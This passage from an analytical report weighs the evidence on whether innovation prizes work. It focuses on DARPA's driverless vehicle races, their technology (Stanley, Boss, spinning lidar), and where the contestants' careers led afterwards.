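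Khan, the best-known critic of prizes, calls their history a cautionary tale. Using records from Britain, France and the United States, Khan argues that prize committees often made arbitrary decisions, that most prizes offered in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had no winner, and that many of the societies that ran them eventually lost faith in them. The winning inventions were also rarely the most important ones.

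Khan's main statistical evidence comes from a later study, *Prestige and Profit*, of several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts in London offered between 1750 and 1850. The Society at first refused to give prizes for patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent. Those with something valuable to sell usually chose the patent, which left the Society with the less valuable inventions.

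This result is convincing for contests that make inventors choose between a prize and a patent, but few modern contests do. The agricultural society let people enter patented machines, and its contests attracted many of the important inventions of the time. Almost two-thirds of the inventions on a standard list of major farm inventions appear in its records. Contests for autonomous systems are more like the society's contests.

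Some of Khan's other objections, such as the losers' wasted spending and the secrecy, also apply to modern contests. The complaint about unclaimed prizes seems weaker, because a sponsor who withholds a threshold prize has at least not paid for a bad machine, and the sheaf binder of 1878 suggests that a better entry can follow a refusal. Arbitrary judging is also less of a danger when a finishing line decides the result than when a panel scores the entries.

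### Experiments with software contests

Software contests allow better comparisons because there are so many. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani analysed 9,661 of them, according to a summary by Challenge Works. With more rivals, the average entrant did worse, as the basic contest model predicts. Extra rivals improved the best entry when the problem drew on several fields of knowledge, but made it worse when the problem was routine.

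A numerical example shows why. Suppose ten teams tackle an unfamiliar problem and their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The best team will score about 85 on average. If the number of teams doubles and discouragement lowers everyone's score by two points, the best score still rises to about 87, because twenty attempts are more likely than ten to include a very good one. On a routine problem, where the standard deviation is only 2, the same change lowers the best score from about 73 to 72.

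The researchers did not assign the number of rivals at random, so contests with many entrants may have differed in other ways. Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons (2021) did use random assignment, in a contest they worked on with Thermo Fisher Scientific, a maker of laboratory equipment. Participants had 54 hours to design software that would help small health-care providers in Mexico share equipment. They were randomly assigned to compete either for a single prize of $15,000 or for ten prizes that added up to the same amount.

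About a third of the participants in each group submitted a design, and average quality was similar. But the judges found the designs more novel when there was only one prize. Almost all of the difference came from teams, whose designs were about 25 per cent more novel with a single prize, while people working alone showed no such effect. This fits the idea that a single large prize rewards risky attempts, since a safe design that would come fifth earns nothing. The experiment had only 184 participants, so the comparison rests on about 60 designs at most. A judge's rating of novelty is also weak evidence of whether anyone could turn the design into a working product.

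A single prize may work less well in a series of contests. Hofstetter and colleagues, whose work Rethink Priorities reviewed, also found more novelty with a single prize, but they found that people who won nothing in one contest made less effort in the next. This matters for robotics, where sponsors often want the same teams to return each year. DARPA's practice of paying several teams in each round of a challenge makes sense given these results, even if it reduces originality somewhat.

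The evidence on outsiders gives some support to the idea that prizes work by recruiting new people. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems posted on a website that more than 12,000 scientists used. People whose field was further from the problem were more likely to solve it. Robot contests are harder for outsiders to enter, though, because they require building a robot rather than working at a desk.

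### The space and car prizes

Studies of large technology prizes are closer to this report's subject, but they are case studies without a comparison group. In the most detailed, Luciano Kay (2011) used interviews, questionnaires, documents and visits to teams to study three space contests: XPRIZE's Ansari prize for spaceflight, its later Google Lunar XPRIZE for a privately funded Moon landing, and NASA's $2 million contest for reusable rocket landers.

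According to Kay, the Ansari prize speeded up projects that were already under way, while the lander contest started work in an area where nobody was active. Of the 26 Ansari teams, 18 were "unconventional", meaning they came from outside the usual industry. Some of the lander teams had backgrounds in software and applied its working methods to rocket building. The Ansari prize is therefore evidence that prizes speed up existing work, and both contests are evidence that prizes attract outsiders. But Kay had to infer what the teams would have done without the prizes, partly from what they said, and people who have spent years on a contest may overestimate its importance.

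Most entrants told Kay that the cash mattered less to them than publicity, credibility and the chance to sell the technology. The prize money helped mainly by attracting attention. The team that won the Ansari prize soon got a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic, worth 25 times the prize. Kay also found that raising money could take time away from engineering.

Estimates of what teams spent vary widely. Kay estimates that teams competing for the Ansari prize spent ten times the purse, but another estimate that Rethink Priorities cites is forty times. The same source gives a ratio of fifty for DARPA's Grand Challenge. Rethink Priorities guesses that a large prize typically draws between two and ten times its purse in private money. It did not check the underlying figures, and it warns that researchers may have picked the more successful prizes to study. It also misreads Brunt and colleagues,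 reporting that the agricultural machines cost three times as much to develop as their makers received in prizes, when the comparison was between the prizes and the sale price of a single machine.

The Google Lunar XPRIZE expired in 2018 without a winner, but whether it failed depends on what it was for. Fiona Murray and colleagues (2012) raised this question about prizes in a study of the Progressive Automotive XPRIZE, a contest for very efficient cars. They observed the contest, interviewed and surveyed participants, and found that the organisers had several goals, including public attention, education and proof that alternatives to ordinary cars could work. A prize could therefore achieve some of its goals without a winner, or miss its main goals even if a team won. This is a fair description, but it makes failure hard to recognise unless the sponsor says beforehand which goals matter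 most.

Murray and colleagues also found that the goal was much harder to define than economic models assume. The organisers wanted a car that was efficient, safe and affordable to make. Even efficiency was hard to measure, because miles per gallon suits petrol engines and does not translate easily to a car that runs on hydrogen. A poor conversion would favour one technology over another. The researchers concluded that organisers should expect to change rules during a contest and need a way to do so fairly for teams already committed to a design.

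### What the reviewers concluded

The reviewers agree that there is little evidence. Williams (2012) wrote that the evidence base for policy was very small and suggested that federal agencies run field experiments. In *The impact of innovation inducement prizes*, Gök (2013) found few evaluations that examined innovation, and even fewer that examined whether it would have happened without the prize. Gök also warned that a badly designed prize could do harm.

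The study of English farm machinery was the only one Rethink Priorities knew of that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on inventive output. The reviewers trusted the direction of the result but doubted that its size would carry over to modern prizes. They ended up less optimistic about inducement prizes than they began, and more optimistic about recognition prizes. The 2020 National Academies workshop aimed mainly to learn from practitioners, and its proceedings are more useful on how to run a prize than on whether prizes work.

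Challenge Works has the clearest stake in whether prizes work, since it has run over 100 of them and sells its services to prize sponsors. In its 2026 review, it calls prizes a "proven tool to spur innovation", but concedes a few pages later that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. The second statement is better supported, and carries more weight because it goes against the organisation's interest. Nesta, another prize organiser, published Gök's paper, though the paper's conclusions are hardly promotional. Williams and Rethink Priorities had no prizes of their own to defend.

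The Rethink Priorities and Challenge Works reviews both rely on the farm machinery study for their main evidence that inducement prizes increase invention. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they relied on different studies, since a flaw in that one study would weaken both.

### From ploughs and software to robots

The contests in these studies differ from robotics contests in ways that affect the results.

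| | Farm machinery shows | Software experiments | Robotics contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | About a year, longer under rotation | 54 hours to ten days | Often one to three years |
| What a loser gives up | Development costs, but the machine may still sell | A few days' work | Months or years of a team's work |
| Likely buyers | Farmers at the show | Mainly the sponsor | Few at first, for many tasks |
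| Contests available for comparison | 98 shows in twelve categories | Many similar contests | Usually one for each task |
| Main measure of success | Patents | Judges' scores | Performance on a course |

People enter contests for more than the cash, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to robotics because it appears in both the Victorian records and the space contests, which had little else in common. The advantage of having many rivals work on an unfamiliar problem should carry over too, because it comes mostly from the greater chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. But having many rivals may discourage teams more in robotics, where they risk years of work rather than a weekend.

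The size of the effects may differ for autonomous systems. A medal for a plough was valuable because farmers were ready to buy ploughs. A company that builds driverless cars may gain as much from winning a race, because a win can attract investors, but a laboratory with a disaster-response robot has few potential customers. An 8 per cent increase in patents also cannot be converted into months saved in developing a working robot.

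One statistical study, a doctoral thesis by Sigurdson (2021) that Rethink Priorities reviewed, concerns autonomous vehicles. It compared university researchers who took part in DARPA's 2005 race with similar researchers who did not, using a sample of more than 1,600. Over the next ten years, participants had 31 per cent more co-authors a year than non-participants, or about four more people. They also published about two more papers a year and worked more often with people from other disciplines. Most of the new co-authors were not from other teams, so meeting rivals at the race does not explain most of the increase.

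Researchers chose whether to enter, and those who like large joint projects may have been more likely to do so. Sigurdson tried to correct for this by comparing participants with non-entrants who had seemed most likely to enter, and by leaving out the top teams. The results changed in size but not in direction. They give some support to the recruitment account, although having more co-authors does not show that a researcher helped build a better vehicle.

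Sigurdson also looked at older robotics papers that participants cited in a journal issue published after the race. Citations to these papers rose 18 per cent more than those to comparable work, though the estimate is very imprecise. The race may have drawn attention to good ideas, but the participants chose their references after seeing which methods worked, and those methods might have become popular without a race.

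A sponsor could get better evidence by rotating prizes among fields, as the agricultural society did. An agency that wants contests for digging, climbing and underwater robots could draw lots for the order, hold one contest at a time and measure progress in all three fields from the start. The fields still waiting would give some idea of what happens without a prize, as long as their engineers did not leave to join the current contest. The agency would also have to keep the later contests secret, or teams might hold back their work until their turn came, as some Victorian plough makers may have done.

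## The driverless vehicle races of 2004 to 2007 and the years that followed

DARPA's races for driverless vehicles are better documented than most contests. The agency reported to Congress on the 2005 race, and the leading teams published long papers on how their vehicles worked and where they failed. Engineers had been building such vehicles for twenty years before the first race, so a comparison with earlier work can show what the contestants added.

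### Two races across the desert

Fifteen vehicles competed in a race across the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004. One crashed into a fence, another reversed when it came to sagebrush, and a few did not move. Sandstorm, from Carnegie Mellon University, got furthest before it took a hairpin bend too fast. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford University's team in the next race, put its distance at 7.3 miles (DARPA says 7.5).

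After no vehicle finished the first race, DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said the aim had been to spark interest in the field. "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course," he said, according to Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004). The result gave him a reason to play down the importance of finishing. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) listed three goals for the second race: to accelerate the technology, to demonstrate a vehicle that could cover rugged ground at useful speeds, and to attract people who had never worked with the military. These goals closely match the acceleration, display and recruitment accounts.

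Of the 195 teams that applied for the 2005 race, 160 were new. DARPA watched the applicants' videos, visited 118 teams, held trials at a speedway for 43 and let 23 start. Teams that did well in the trials also did well in the race, which suggests that luck didn't decide the result.

Small errors could be serious on the 132-mile course in Nevada, which had soft sand beside the track in many places and, near the end, a steep, narrow pass with a sheer drop on one side. But the rules removed some problems. Two hours before the start, each team received 2,935 GPS points marking the route, along with speed limits, so the vehicles didn't have to plan a route. When a fast vehicle caught a slower one, DARPA paused the slower one, and the other drove round it as a stationary obstacle.

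Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. Four vehicles finished within the ten-hour limit. A fifth, a large truck called TerraMax, stopped at sunset, spent the night in the desert with its engine running and finished the next day, after about 13 hours of driving. By DARPA's count, all but one of the 23 vehicles went further than the best vehicle of 2004.

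The 2005 race comes closest of the three to a pure test of a prize, because DARPA did not let teams charge their costs to a government contract. Even so, the $2 million purse was a small part of what the agency spent. DARPA put the cost of running the event at another $7.8 million. Tweney, in *Eyes on the Prize*, reports a DARPA estimate of $22 million for the Grand Challenge, which may include the first race.

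### The race through traffic

In 2007 DARPA moved the race to the streets of a former air base in Victorville, California. The robots had to keep to their lanes, take turns at junctions, merge, park and find another route when a road was closed. They shared the streets with each other and with 30 professional drivers in Ford saloons. DARPA's officials judged how well the robots followed California's driving rules and gave time penalties for bad driving. Stanford's new car, Junior, crossed the line a minute before Carnegie Mellon's Boss, but the two had started at different times, and Boss won.

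| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets |
| Teams that applied | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 in time | 6 |
| Winning time | None | 6 h 53 min | 4 h 10 min |
| Prizes | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Development money from DARPA | None | None | Up to $1 million each for 11 teams |

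The last row makes 2007 harder to interpret. DARPA (2006) invited teams to apply for development money when it announced the race, and eleven received it, according to The Future of Things. DARPA may therefore have paid out as much as $11 million in advance, about three times the prize money. New Atlas reported that DARPA's authority to pay cash prizes lapsed, and that it planned to hand out trophies instead until a senior defence official approved the money. It would be useful to know whether any team reduced its effort in the meantime.

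A chase car followed every robot, and the car's driver could pause the robot by radio or, in an emergency, shut off its engine. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) lists seven collisions or close calls between robots in about six hours. In three of the close calls, officials paused robots before they touched. The officials had helped to cause one of these three by pausing a robot in a lane that another had already begun to enter, and they then had to pause the second robot too.

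The best-known collision was between MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet, which bumped sides at low speed. One cause was that Talos's software treated an object as moving only if it appeared to travel faster than 3 metres a second, or about 7 miles an hour. A lower threshold would often have made fixed objects seem to move as Talos drove past them. But with this one, Talos treated a car creeping forward as a fixed obstacle and planned its path around the car's current position. Neither robot's software could anticipate what the other would do, and both gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to keeping their distance.

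Talos had hit another slow-moving robot, the German entry Caroline, about ninety minutes before the Cornell collision. DARPA calls the Cornell collision "the first true accident of the day" and does not mention the earlier one. The teams' logs are a better source for a contest's safety record than the organiser's summary.

Eleven robots each had 60 miles to drive, so together they covered at most 660 miles. They had two collisions with each other, or at least one for every 330 miles. American drivers at the time covered about half a million miles per police-recorded crash, although many bumps this gentle are never reported to the police. Six robots had shown they could drive in a town, but each had a person behind it ready to stop it.

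### How Stanley decided where to drive

DARPA told the desert teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the course. The hard part was the software. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) describe in *Stanley* how their car distinguished road from obstacles.

Five lasers on Stanley's roof measured the height of the ground ahead. In the simplest version, the software marked a patch of ground as an obstacle if two measurements there differed by more than 15 centimetres. This worked badly on bumpy roads, where the computer could misjudge the car's tilt. An error of half a degree makes a point 25 metres ahead appear about 22 centimetres too high or too low, so the software can mistake flat road for an obstacle. In the team's test data, it marked 12.6 per cent of good road as obstacles.

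The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between the two measurements. Two points measured at the same instant share the same tilt error, so it largely cancels out, but a moment later the error has changed. The improved software therefore reported an obstacle only if

$$\Pr(|Z_1 - Z_2| > \delta) > \alpha$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two heights, $\delta$ is the difference that counts as an obstacle, and $\alpha$ sets how sure the software has to be. It treated the height difference as more uncertain the further apart in time the measurements were.

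Stanley learned the settings for this test from a human driver. Ground that the driver crossed counted as drivable, and a strip on either side counted as obstacle. This was crude, since much of the strip was flat, but it saved the team from labelling the ground by hand. With the new test and the learned settings, the share of good road marked as obstacle fell from 12.6 to 0.002 per cent. The share of the roadside marked as obstacle hardly changed, so Stanley had not become worse at detecting obstacles.

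Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles about 22 metres away, far enough for 25 miles an hour, but the team thought the car needed to reach 35. They added a camera with software that learned, as the car moved, the colour of the ground the lasers had just found drivable, and then looked for the same colours up to 70 metres ahead. When Stanley drove from tarmac onto grass, the software adapted in less than a second. It controlled only the car's speed, because a change of colour is often harmless. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without it Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes and might have lost to Sandstorm.

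Stanley's developers measured the average distance between failures serious enough for a person to take over. It was about 1 mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005. If such failures happen at random, a car that averages 20 miles between them has about one chance in 700 of covering 132 miles without one. It would need to average 190 miles between failures to have an even chance. Stanley completed its last 418 miles of testing before the qualifying trials without such a failure.

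This helps explain why nobody finished in 2004 and five vehicles did in 2005. Vehicles can improve steadily for months and still have almost no chance of finishing a long course, until several become reliable enough at about the same time. The results make progress look more sudden than it was, although going from 1 mile to hundreds in under a year was still fast.

### The spinning lidar and Boss's three layers

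The spinning lidar is the clearest example of a device that came out of the contests. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser light. Each of Stanley's lasers scanned a single line across the road, so the car had to move forward to build up a picture. For the 2005 race David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, put 64 lasers on a rotating head that scanned in every direction. Hall's Team DAD covered only 26 miles and did not win a prize.

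By 2007 Velodyne was selling a version of Hall's lidar for about $75,000, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025), and both Boss and Talos carried one. Competition among manufacturers has since brought the price of lidar down to a few hundred dollars. The contest gave Hall a problem to work on and then customers, which mattered more than the prize money. It is harder to credit the race with the later fall in price, which depended on carmakers wanting lidars in large numbers.

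Boss had to make decisions that Stanley never faced, such as whose turn it was at a junction. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) divides Boss's planning into three layers. The top layer chose the streets, comparing routes by travel time and avoiding any that Boss had found blocked. The middle layer decided when to change lanes, when to enter a junction and what to do if the car got stuck.

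The bottom layer planned the car's movements. On a road, it drew a line along the middle of the lane and picked several points a fixed distance ahead, some on the line and some to either side. For each point, it calculated one smooth path and one that began with a sharp turn. It then scored all the paths for closeness to obstacles, distance from the middle of the lane and smoothness, and Boss followed the path with the best score. In a car park, where there was no lane to follow, a different planner searched over the car's position, heading and direction of travel (forward or reverse).

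The layered design also made it easier to recover from mistakes. If a path was blocked, the middle layer could give the bottom layer a new goal without replanning the whole journey. If that failed, the top layer could search for another street.

### What the teams inherited

Researchers were already building self-driving vehicles in the 1980s. Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle with DARPA funding, and in 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace. Carnegie Mellon started its Navlab vehicles at about the same time. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers and then worked on PROMETHEUS, a large European research programme that ran from 1987 to 1995.

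By the end of that programme, cars could already steer themselves for long distances on motorways. In 1995 one of Dickmanns's cars drove from Munich to Denmark and back in ordinary traffic, at up to 175 kilometres an hour. Its longest stretch without human help was 158 kilometres. In the same year, Navlab 5 steered itself for 98 per cent of a trip across the United States, while a person worked the pedals. Stanley covered 212 kilometres with nobody on board, but on an empty track, and Thrun and colleagues state that it could not drive in traffic.

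| Element | Earlier work | What the race teams added |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a human driver | Dean Pomerleau's neural network learned to steer a Navlab vehicle | Stanley learned which ground was drivable, and its lasers trained its camera on the move |
| Three-dimensional laser sensing | The Autonomous Land Vehicle carried a scanning laser | 64 beams, a view in all directions and a product that others could buy |
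| Planning in layers | Common in robotics by the 1990s | Rules for junctions, lane changes and recovery from mistakes |
| Driving in traffic | Motorways, with a person ready to take over | Town streets, with nobody on board |

Most of the basic ideas were therefore older than the races, and the teams' main achievement was to make those ideas work together for hours without human help. DARPA's report to Congress suggests that a contest suited this task because research on a single component can succeed without the component ever becoming part of a working vehicle, while in a race only the whole vehicle's performance counts. Thrun and colleagues add that the need for speed ruled out many established methods for off-road driving.

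DARPA also funded off-road research through ordinary contracts. Its PerceptOR programme began in 2001 and tested robots on ground their builders had not seen. From 2004, its LAGR programme gave identical small robots to several laboratories. Some LAGR groups taught their robots to judge distant ground using what they had learned from sensing the ground nearby. Contract researchers were therefore developing one of Stanley's best ideas at about the same time, though on robots that moved at little more than walking pace.

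Each race also made the next one easier. Before the 2007 final, the leaders of MIT's team told Xconomy (*MIT Plans to Win DARPA Robot Car Challenge*) that equipping a car to drive itself had become fairly easy, partly because of the earlier races. Teams could spend more time on how the car should behave.

### The goal that Congress set for 2015

In its defence act for 2001, Congress set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Because the act asked for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", a vehicle that a soldier steered by radio would presumably have counted. Urmson and colleagues write that most experts believed existing research programmes could not deliver the technology in time, and that DARPA started the races in response. Amato recounts in *Jump-Starting Innovation* that attacks on convoys in Iraq then strengthened DARPA's resolve.

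After the 2007 race, DARPA maintained that the military could now deploy driverless vehicles within Congress's timetable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes*. But the armed forces missed the goal by a wide margin. In 2015 American ground combat vehicles still had crews, apart from small robots for jobs such as bomb disposal.

Timothy Grayson, a DARPA official who judged the original race, gives some of the reasons in SPIE's *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation*. A robotic supply truck would have to connect to several differently designed command systems, and the soldiers in the convoy would have to learn to work with it, but the races tested neither. In 2009 the Pentagon had also cancelled Future Combat Systems, a huge programme that DARPA had named as a likely user of the technology.

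Some of the technology moved into military use, though mostly as demonstrations and prototypes. Oshkosh, the company behind TerraMax, demonstrated a driverless version of an army supply truck three months after the 2005 race, and later developed a vehicle for the Marines. The missed goal is strong evidence that the races alone did not get robots into service. It is weaker evidence about whether they speeded up the research, because an army can decline to buy a machine that works.

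### From the air base to paid rides

Google started its driverless car project in 2009 with Thrun in charge and several other contestants on the staff. By October 2010 its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with people ready to take over. The project became the company Waymo, which began charging passengers near Phoenix in 2018, usually with a safety driver in the car. In October 2020, thirteen years after Boss won at Victorville, Waymo began offering the general public there rides with nobody at the wheel.

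According to Buntz, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by 2025. Its cars had covered 96 million miles without a driver by June of that year. Waymo reported 79 per cent fewer crashes that set off an airbag than human drivers would have had. In China, Baidu provided 1.4 million rides in the first quarter of 2025, or about 108,000 a week.

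Part of the long delay arose because the 2007 race course had no pedestrians or traffic lights. Boss's team relied mainly on lasers and radar because it thought direct measurements of distance and speed would be more useful in the race than camera images, which contain more information but are harder to interpret. That was sensible for the race, but a taxi has to tell a child from a litter bin and a red light from a green one. Computers became much better at this after 2012, when large neural networks began to win image-recognition contests.

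The other part was proving that the cars were safe. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. A company's cars would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death for it to be 95 per cent confident that their death rate was lower. Less serious crashes are more frequent, so a company could compare those rates sooner, but even that would take millions of miles. A six-hour race can show that a car is promising, but can't do much to shorten this stage.

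### How many years did the races save?

The best evidence that the races saved several years is that no research programme in the decade before them had built a vehicle that could drive itself for hours with nobody on board, even though the parts were available. Long automated motorway drives had been possible since 1995, and lasers and computers good enough for Stanley were on sale. Stanley ran its race software on just three computers with laptop processors. Two years after DARPA announced the first race, four vehicles crossed the desert within the time limit, and two years after that, six drove through a town. Better hardware explains little of the improvement between 2004 and 2005, because the main problem was software.

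Germany, which was arguably ahead in 1995 and held no such race, provides a rough comparison. In 2013 a Mercedes drove about 100 kilometres through towns and countryside with a person ready to take over. Google's cars had been making similar drives for about three years by then. By mid-2025 no German company had a driverless taxi service to compare with Waymo's. Other differences may help explain this gap, since Google had far more money to spend on a distant goal and German carmakers may have preferred to sell driver assistance to their existing customers. Germans also took part in the American races, as Volkswagen helped to build Stanley and German engineers entered Caroline. China is even less useful as a comparison, because it soon held races of its own.

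The races may have speeded up the technology only a little. The 2004 result is a poor baseline for measuring progress because teams had only about a year to prepare, so their vehicles probably did worse than the existing technology allowed. Nobody tested this by running an older research vehicle over the course. Carnegie Mellon's vehicles, which came second and third in 2005, also drew on two decades of government-funded research at the university. LAGR shows that learning to recognise drivable ground did not depend on a prize.

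Driverless trucks in mines also suggest that the gain from the races was small. Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer that took no part in the races, had them in commercial use at a Chilean copper mine by 2008. Buntz reports that Komatsu's trucks have since moved more than 10 billion tonnes. A mine is much easier for a driverless vehicle than a street, since the owner can keep other people away. Still, this suggests that where the surroundings were simple enough and a customer was willing to pay, driverless vehicles arrived at about the same time without a contest.

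Even if the races brought the first complete vehicles forward by years, they may not have brought driverless taxis forward by as much. Suppose a taxi company needs experienced engineers and good image recognition before it can start five years of testing, and image recognition became good enough in 2015. With the races, the engineers are ready in 2009 and the service opens in 2020. If the engineers would have been ready in 2014 without the races, the service would still have opened in 2020, and the races saved no time. If they would not have been ready until 2018, the service would have opened in 2023, and the races saved three years.

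The races probably brought forward the first vehicles that could drive for hours with nobody on board, perhaps by three to five years. No other programme at the time was close to completing such a vehicle, and the deadlines forced teams to finish one. The races probably also brought forward the spinning lidar. It seems plausible that they brought forward paid service by anything from zero to about three years. Much depends on whether Google would have started in 2009 without a team that had already built such cars for the races.

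## Where contestants went and which countries copied the contests

Google co-founder Larry Page asked Sebastian Thrun to build a driverless car team in 2009. According to New Equipment Digest (2017), Thrun's first five hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge. Supporters of the races often cite careers like these. Amato writes that the contests "effectively recruited a diverse talent pool".

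A contest can affect careers by recruiting people from other fields, introducing people already in the field to each other, or showing employers and investors whom to back. Only recruitment makes the field larger, but the other two may still speed up its progress.

### From the races to the car companies

The table follows some of the best-known contestants, mainly from the accounts in New Equipment Digest and Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019).

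| Person | Part in the races | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson | Led Carnegie Mellon's team in 2007 | Google from 2009; co-founded Aurora in 2017 |
| Bryan Salesky | Led Carnegie Mellon's software work in 2007 | Google; co-founded Argo AI in 2016 |
| Dave Ferguson | Led Carnegie Mellon's planning group in 2007 | Google; co-founded Nuro in 2016 |
| Anthony Levandowski | Member of Stanford's team in 2007 | Google; co-founded the truck company Otto in 2016 |
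| Jesse Levinson | Wrote algorithms for Stanford's 2007 car | Co-founded Zoox in 2014 |
| Edwin Olson | Doctoral student on MIT's 2007 team | Co-founded May Mobility in 2017 |
| Kyle Vogt | MIT undergraduate who helped build a pickup for 2004 | Co-founded Cruise in 2013 |

Most of these people were already in or near robotics before the races. Urmson and Ferguson had trained as roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, and Levinson and Olson were students at universities with strong robotics groups. A race may have persuaded some students to stay in the field. Vogt could be one of them, though he co-founded the video site Twitch before returning to cars. The clearest recruit from outside is David Hall, the loudspeaker maker who built the spinning lidar.

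There is also little evidence that the races introduced the founders to each other. Google brought together people from the rival Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, but Thrun had taught at Carnegie Mellon until 2003, when Urmson was a student there, so the two could easily have met there. The other four early hires had been on Thrun's team. Sigurdson's findings on co-authors also support this conclusion.

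The races probably did more to show what the contestants could do. Page flew in to watch the 2007 final. He already knew Thrun, so he may have learned mainly that a car could drive itself through a town. Few others were ready to pay for the next step. General Motors, Carnegie Mellon's main sponsor, filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Larry Burns, General Motors' former head of research, told New Equipment Digest that carmakers had expected the technology between 2030 and 2040. He thought Google's founders had brought the industry forward by at least a decade. Burns was by then a consultant to Waymo, and his estimate seems too high because driverless taxis also had to wait for better image recognition.

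Later investors could consider more than race results. When Ford promised up to $1 billion to Argo AI in 2017, Salesky had already worked on Google's cars. If the race helped him get that job, it contributed to Ford's decision only indirectly.

The 2007 race seems to have brought Torc Robotics customers. According to Torc's *14 Years After the DARPA Urban Challenge*, the company already existed when its staff entered with students from Virginia Tech, and it began working for the Defense Department immediately after they came third. Torc later worked with Caterpillar and then with Daimler, on driverless trucks.

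### A cyber team and an underground team

ForAllSecure, which won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, was also an established group. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Protecting the World's Software*, three of the university's alumni founded it in 2012. DARPA launched the contest a year later. One of the founders, David Brumley, writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that researchers at the university had worked on the problem for over a decade.

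The contest made ForAllSecure's work visible to buyers. The company won a Pentagon contract in 2017, and a comment in CyberScoop's report on the deal calls the contest the first time people "saw autonomy in cyber". In 2020 it won a larger defence contract, worth up to $45 million. But the company stayed small. It had 11 employees and had raised at least $36 million when the security firm Bugcrowd bought it in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Bugcrowd acquires Mayhem Security to advance AI-powered security testing*. Members of another finalist team, Disekt, also got consulting offers and jobs from American companies after the contest.

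Ali Agha led CoSTAR, a team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Caltech and MIT, in the Subterranean Challenge. The team came second in the tunnel round and first in the urban round, according to DARPA's *Dr. Ali Agha*. Agha later co-founded FieldAI, which makes software for robots in places such as construction sites. The company dates its founding to 2023. It has since raised over $400 million, according to Intel Capital's *FieldAI Announces Over $400M in Funds Raised to Advance Embodied AI*.

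Again, the contest recruited none of the people described here from another field. Agha had worked on drones and driverless cars at Qualcomm before joining NASA, and had led research on robots that explore lava caves. The contest didn't introduce the founders either, since Agha first worked with David Fan at NASA, according to Contrary Research. CoSTAR's win may have impressed investors, since FieldAI lists it in its company history. But FieldAI raised its money during a boom in robotics investment, so it's hard to tell how much the win contributed. The contest also gave the team years of practice with robots without a map or GPS, which may have mattered more than the publicity.

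### What a family tree leaves out

Shift Magazine's "DARPA family tree" lists eleven companies, all of which trace back to teams from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, MIT or Virginia Tech. It leaves out what happened to almost all the other contestants.

Such a family tree starts with successful companies and traces their founders back to the contests, so it cannot show whether a race increased the number of founders. Measuring that effect requires finding the share of contestants who founded companies and comparing it with the share among similar people who did not enter. If the 89 teams that applied in 2007 had 20 members each, and 18 of these 1,780 people later started driverless vehicle companies, the share would be about 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of similar engineers who never entered a race also started such companies, the race had no effect. If only 0.2 per cent of them did, the race multiplied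 the number of founders among contestants by five.

The tree also leaves out successful companies with no contestants, such as Komatsu with its mining trucks. A tree of surviving companies would be smaller today, because Argo AI closed in 2022 and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024, but the effect of the races on their founders' careers would be unchanged.

Asking the founders doesn't solve the problem, since they can't know what they would have done without the races.

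### A study of everyone who entered

A better study would start with DARPA's application lists. Researchers would record every team member's field, job and publications before the race, and match each member with a similar person who did not enter. They would then follow both groups for at least ten years.

Such a study could measure the three effects separately. For recruitment, the researchers would look only at entrants from other fields. If 30 per cent of these entrants worked on autonomous systems ten years later, against 10 per cent of their matches, the race recruited 20 of every 100. For introductions, they would count the companies and papers that members of rival teams produced together, and compare that with the number from similar groups that never met at a race. For the effect on investors, they could compare teams that only just qualified for the final with teams that only just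 missed it. These teams should have been about equally good, but only the finalists performed in front of Page and the other guests. This comparison would be rough because each race had so few finalists.

Even if contestants were matched with people who had the same record, those who enter a hard contest may be more ambitious. A sponsor could address this by filling some of the places by lottery.

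Nobody appears to have tracked the careers of contestants in DARPA's races against a comparison group. Berger and Rumpe (2014), in *Autonomous Driving*, reviewed what all eleven finalist teams of 2007 published over the next five years. At least some of the finalists' researchers stayed in the field and moved on to problems that the race left out, such as detecting pedestrians and traffic lights. But the review covers only papers and has no comparison group. Sigurdson's thesis has a comparison group but measures papers and co-authors rather than careers.

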